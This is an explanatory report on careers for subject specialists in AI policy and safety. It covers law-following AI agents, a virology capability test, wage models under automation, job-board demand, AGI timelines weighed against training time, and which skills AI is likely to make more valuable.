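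Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Whoever drafts that guidance will need to know what the labs want to discuss and which parts the law already allows.

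Legal scholars also work on the design of AI systems. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into computer code, the approach earlier scholars had imagined. They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving the agents rights. Lawyers would still have to decide which laws an agent must follow strictly and what it should do when the law is unclear.

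### Biology and economics

AI developers need biologists to find out whether a model's answers could help someone cause a pandemic. An ordinary biology exam is a poor test, because most of its answers are in textbooks. The more worrying knowledge is practical, such as how to work out why an experiment failed, and people usually learn it in a laboratory.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped create a test of this kind. Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues describe it in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). Dozens of virologists with doctoral-level expertise contributed to its 322 questions, which are about solving problems in laboratory work and may include images. For each question, the test-taker has to select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

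Virologists who took the test scored 22.1% on average, even though they answered questions in their own areas and could use the internet. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Several generations of stronger models have come out since.

A 22% score among specialists might mean that the questions are very hard, or that experts disagree about the answers. Only other virologists can tell which, so reviewing questions matters as much as writing them. The test measures the quality of a model's advice, but not whether a beginner could carry it out. The people who write the test also have to be careful about who sees the questions, because the material is sensitive and a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score.

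Economists model what happens as AI takes over more work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, divides all human work into small tasks that machines take over in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay. But companies also accumulate more machines, which pushes wages up by raising output and making the remaining human tasks more valuable.

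If automation is slow enough, the second effect is larger and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse because people then compete with machines at everything. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. The model doesn't predict which scenario will happen, because nobody has measured how complex the hardest human tasks are. But it gives governments a reason to watch how fast automation proceeds compared with investment.

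### How narrow should a policy specialist be?

All these specialists depend on officials who can use their knowledge. A biosecurity specialist who sometimes passes ideas to people in Washington has argued that ambitious newcomers to policy usually aim too broadly. They design new United Nations bodies or study abstract game theory, and spend months on strategy without finding out whether any decision-maker wants the result. The specialist recommends mastering a dull and very specific subject instead, such as liability law, companies' checks on their customers, or what a president can do without Congress.

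An official can't act on a request for better disease monitoring. A usable proposal names the agency that should act, the office it should instruct and the requirement that should change. One of the most successful people the specialist had met in biosecurity started by analysing obscure government budgets. The specialist's own list of suggested subjects took about half an hour to write and probably included some dead ends. Even so, a person who pursues a concrete subject that leads nowhere gets feedback and can move on.

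The list included the large bills that Congress regularly renews, such as the annual defence bill. This looks like a good choice in hindsight, since supporters of the chip bills were trying to pass them that way in 2026. The new rule on renting chips also has the recommended form, with a threshold, a definition of who needs a licence and a date.

One economist disagreed, pointing out that rigorous work on broad questions has also been influential. As a PhD student, Michael Webb wrote about whether new ideas are getting harder to find, and he later held senior positions in the British government and at Google DeepMind. The European Union's carbon market came quite directly from abstract research in economics. In the economist's view, the real problem is bad strategy research that nobody reviews, and a young researcher can avoid it by working within an academic discipline or at an organisation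 with high standards.

Other critics thought the suggested subjects were too far from the most important questions. One preferred questions such as where the biggest gaps in US export controls on China are and how to close them. But anyone who tried to answer these would soon be studying customer checks and licensing rules, so the disagreement is partly about where to start.

In reply, a lawyer estimated that a US lawyer or a dedicated law student would need between a week and six months to answer each question on the list. Another reply took only a few lines to answer the question of whether a company could patent a dangerous technology to stop others from misusing it. A US patent requires a full public description of the invention, so it would spread the knowledge and protect the invention for at most 20 years. When a question has a stable answer, asking an existing expert takes much less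 work than becoming one. Years of specialisation make more sense for a subject like export controls, where the rules and the technology keep changing.

People with experience of government added that the best place to learn such a subject is a government job. Officials find out what everyone in an agency already knows, where the gaps are and which procedures block a change. One of them had found that getting a policy job depends little on knowing a particular topic, and recommended that people try for one early, partly to find out whether they like the work. Another argued that people who want to influence policy should become policymakers themselves, which usually requires broad skills. Specialists can do this too, as Foster did, although he had a long career in physics before he entered Congress.

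## Whether the expertise pays off: demand, training time and automation

### What employers advertise for

The 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough idea of which skills employers want. In 2026 a fellow who studied recruitment for AI safety analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from the board, covering March 2023 to March 2026. Each posting has up to three tags for the main skills the job requires.

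| Tag | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations (included strategy until mid-2024) | 702 | 19.2% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Legal | 44 | 1.2% |

Of the 44 legal postings, 27 also asked for policy skills, 25 for research skills and 19 for both. The analyst concluded that legal skills are not in very high demand and that the field probably does not need to attract lawyers. But in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that May, Todd said "We need lots of lawyers", and also mentioned historians, economists and engineers who could work on biosecurity.

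Both could be right if few suitable lawyers apply. The board listed about 15 legal jobs a year, which would be plenty for ten qualified applicants but far too few for 500. The analysis has no data on applicants, and Todd gave no figures. A practising lawyer can find out with little effort by applying, but a student who goes to law school for these jobs takes a much bigger risk.

The analysis does not measure demand for most fields in the profile, because the tags name skills rather than subjects. A job for a virologist who tests AI models would probably be tagged as research, and one for a chip engineer at a think tank as research or policy. Many jobs, particularly senior ones, never appear on the board, and one posting may be for several hires. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, so the data partly reflect its view of what matters.

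Information security is the main exception, since it is both a tag and one of the five main specialisms in the 2026 career guide. Six leading AI companies asked for it in almost half of their 645 postings, more often than they asked for software engineering or research.

The tags also support the profile's remark that economics is valuable in combination with another skill set. Nearly half of the policy and software postings were also tagged for research skills. Specialists who want to run an organisation need different skills. Of 349 leadership roles, 52% had the management tag and fewer than 9% had the research tag. According to 80,000 Hours, the skills most in demand in a September 2025 survey of more than 20 AI safety organisations were those of operations staff, communications leads and research managers, none of which is a subject specialism.

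A defender of the profile can reply that a field may badly need experts even if it needs only a few. AI hardware looked like such a field when Grunewald counted its specialists in 2023. The number of job postings doesn't measure how much good each hire would do. But a small field is also easy to fill. Someone who starts training when there are two experts may find ten by the time they finish, and if the gap has closed, they will have little use for the knowledge elsewhere.

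### Training time and AI timelines

A specialist also needs time to use what they have learned. In early 2023 an 80,000 Hours adviser, writing in a personal capacity, considered the case of a six-year PhD. A public forecast at the time gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, would arrive after January 2029, and a 9% chance that it already existed. If that 9% is left out, and work done after AGI arrives is worthless, a six-year delay preserves 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of the value of the person's career. To justify the delay, the PhD would have to make them slightly more than twice as useful.

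The adviser thought such forecasts were too unreliable to take literally, and expected choosing a suitable path to matter more. 80,000 Hours made the same argument about machine learning PhDs when it announced its skills series later that year. One critic replied that shorter timelines should still lead fewer people to do PhDs, because only those with an unusually good fit would gain enough to justify the delay.

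Some forecasts have since become much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

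Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by the podcaster Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and data.

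Neither forecast alone is a sound basis for planning a degree, because such forecasts can change within months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts, made less than three months before METR's later estimate, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November.

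To see how much the date of automation matters, suppose that two people start training in January 2027, one for five years and the other for six months. Neither does useful work while training, and human work loses all its value on a certain date.

| Human work loses its value | Useful years after five years' training | Useful years after six months' training | How productive the longer-trained person must be per year to break even |
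|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0 | 0.5 | Cannot break even |
| January 2033 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 times |
| January 2045 | 13 | 17.5 | About 1.35 times |

A person who doesn't know the date has to average over all three. If they are equally likely, the long route gives about 4.7 useful years on average (14 ÷ 3) and the short route about 7.8 (23.5 ÷ 3), so the longer-trained person has to be about 1.7 times as productive to contribute as much. With a 50% chance of 2028, 30% of 2033 and 20% of 2045, the figure rises only to about 1.9, because most of the useful years on either route come from the 2045 case. This supports the adviser's warning against treating a median forecast as a deadline.

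The calculation treats every year of work as equally valuable, but Todd doubts this. In the 80,000 Hours interview he described three scenarios. AI companies may automate their own research within a couple of years, which could lead to AGI between 2028 and 2030. Limits on computing power and other bottlenecks may delay this automation until the early 2030s. Or current methods may stop producing gains and progress may stall, potentially for decades. Work done before an early AGI could matter more because fewer people would be prepared for it. But someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

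Todd therefore suggests that young people put more weight on the middle scenario, while established professionals, who have less career capital left to gain, can focus on the short one. If his multiple of ten also applied to specialist training, five years of training would be worthwhile even in the 2033 case. But he offered the multiple as a guess, and it includes the seniority and contacts that people gain in office, which a degree does not provide.

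#### Is a PhD really a delay?

The illustration also undervalues PhDs, because doctoral students do research. The adviser compared a PhD to an entry-level research job and cited a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a PhD. If a student produces half as much per year as the person who trained for six months, the break-even figure falls from 5.5 to 3 in the 2033 case and from 1.35 to about 1.15 in the 2045 case. It falls less where students spend their first year or two mostly in classes, as they often do in the United States.

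*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an EA Forum essay by someone who left a German PhD in technical AI safety, argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world. Academics often don't know which problems are urgent inside AI companies, they lack the computing power for some experiments, and they may wait months to learn whether an idea worked. A PhD takes three to seven years, and employers in machine learning care more about evidence of good work than about degrees. One reader replied that a PhD is still the easiest way for someone without one to get paid to do research, and that a student can choose a useful topic and attend fellowships during the PhD.

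The essay's argument about credentials is much stronger for machine learning than for the profile's other fields. Its author concedes that a doctorate can add credibility in AI governance. Someone who wants to lead research in virology has few other ways to get the necessary training, so skipping the PhD to start work earlier would mean choosing a different career.

Todd's advice on moving into AI work within months is mostly for people who already have a skill. A lawyer may be able to learn enough about AI in a few months, but learning law takes longer. Todd recommends taking a crash course in the main problems and organisations, then asking people in the field how someone with that background could help. He then suggests applying to many jobs and fellowships, with a project to show employers. He warns that many of the jobs are very competitive, and suggests that people who get no offers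 spend a year or two learning something useful elsewhere.

### Which skills gain value

Automation could reduce the value of expertise well before it replaces all human work, but it can also raise that value. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours identifies four kinds of skill that AI is likely to make more valuable and recommends looking for skills that fit at least two of them.

Skills that are hard to automate include working in unpredictable physical surroundings and managing long projects with no clear measure of success. Developers train AI partly by letting it attempt a problem and grading the result, which is difficult when the result takes years to appear.

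Skills needed for AI development become more useful as AI improves. They include directing AI systems and understanding chips, robotics, data centres and security.

Skills keep their value when the work becomes cheaper if they produce things people want far more of. If prices fell, people would probably buy more healthcare, but they would not file more tax returns.

Skills that are hard for others to learn bring higher pay for longer, because new workers cannot quickly meet a rise in demand. In northern Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, union electricians on commercial sites earn about 37% more than the national union average.

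Todd (2025) matches these kinds of skill to four ideas in economics in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*: low substitution, complementarity, elastic demand for the product and inelastic supply of labour. Expertise in AI hardware fits at least two of them, since the AI industry needs it and few people can learn it quickly. Inelastic supply seems to favour long training in general, but in the guide 80,000 Hours also prefers skills that are fast to learn relative to their value, and calls eight years of medical school much riskier than it used to be. The best choice is then a skill that most people would learn slowly but a particular person can learn quickly, such as export controls for a chip engineer.

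### The difference between 99% and 100%

80,000 Hours supports its optimism about wages with a model from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment pays for computing power. Developers use some of this computing power to train AI, which increases the share of tasks AI can do, and the rest to run AI as "digital workers". As in Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks that still need people become more valuable until machines can do everything.

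80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold until around 2037 and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages instead keep rising indefinitely, and everyone works on that 1%.

The gap between the early 2030s and 2037 matters when comparing training times. Companies need time to build enough computing capacity to replace everyone, so human work can remain valuable for years after AI can do it. A specialist who wants to influence how AI develops may have less time, because the most important decisions could come before wages fall.

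The model is less reassuring for individual specialists than for workers on average. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), considers only two extremes, in which people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. The good outcome at 99% depends on people being able to move to other work. An immunologist cannot easily become an electrician, so their pay could collapse while the average rises.

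The model's figures deserve little weight. Epoch AI warns that they are not its own forecasts and are more useful for showing general patterns than for predicting quantities. The model also assumes that software can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. Erdil, who started the project, still expects full automation around 2040.

### Is expertise the last thing to go?

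80,000 Hours claims that "true expertise" will probably be among the last things AI automates, because original insight and research taste (good judgement about which questions to pursue) are messy skills that take years to show results. Experts are also better at directing AI and catching its mistakes.

In a note to the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours said that AI could not yet produce novel conceptual insights. That is no longer a safe assumption in mathematics, one of the most demanding fields. In November 2026, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written for the automatic proof checker Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

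The guide's explanation is that a computer can check a mathematical proof immediately, so developers can train AI on a huge number of graded attempts. How long people take to master a subject is therefore a poor predictor of how long AI will take. It matters more whether someone can check the answers quickly and cheaply. By that standard, applied mathematics, one of the guide's second-tier fields, looks more exposed to automation than knowledge of Chinese politics.

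AI research is harder to check, since an experiment can take weeks and its importance may be unclear for longer, but AI is getting better at it too. METR's estimate implies that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at one leading company. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their forecasting model to that estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched a median human researcher's in the typical case. This result is inferred from a model rather than tested directly, but it is evidence against treating taste as a permanent human advantage.

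In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn. A new employee picks up how an office works, which clients are difficult and what went wrong last time, and specialists acquire much of their knowledge in the same way.

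### What people may still have to do

Even when AI can supply the knowledge, a job may need a person for other reasons, most clearly in law. Despite its warning about training as a lawyer, 80,000 Hours expects the skills of lawyers who deal with clients and set direction to become more valuable. Somebody has to take legal responsibility for important decisions, and lawyers control who may practise. These protections preserve the role more than the number of jobs, since one lawyer can take responsibility for far more work if AI drafts it. They also help established lawyers more than students, who usually start with the routine work that AI does best.

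Physical work protects biologists from automation for longer, so those who work at the bench are much safer than those who mainly interpret data on a computer. By 2025, AI models had outscored virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but someone still has to grow the cells and run the experiment. 80,000 Hours notes that the world makes robots in the millions, while automating all physical jobs would take about a billion.

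Trust is harder to rely on. Voters may want real people to make political decisions, and an official may prefer advice from an expert they know, but people can abandon such preferences when the alternative is cheaper. Todd's example is that most couples would like live musicians at their wedding but use a recording because it is so much cheaper. A ministry with a small budget might treat expert advice in the same way.

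The best reason to keep learning things that AI already knows is to be able to oversee its work. Software such as Lean can check each step of a mathematical proof, but no program can confirm that smugglers can't defeat a chip's location check, or that a court will read an exemption the way a company hopes. An expert who reviews AI's work on such questions needs to know enough to notice mistakes. Reviewing may employ fewer people than the work it replaces. If AI takes over the junior jobs in which today's experts learned, employers will also have to find another way to train reviewers.
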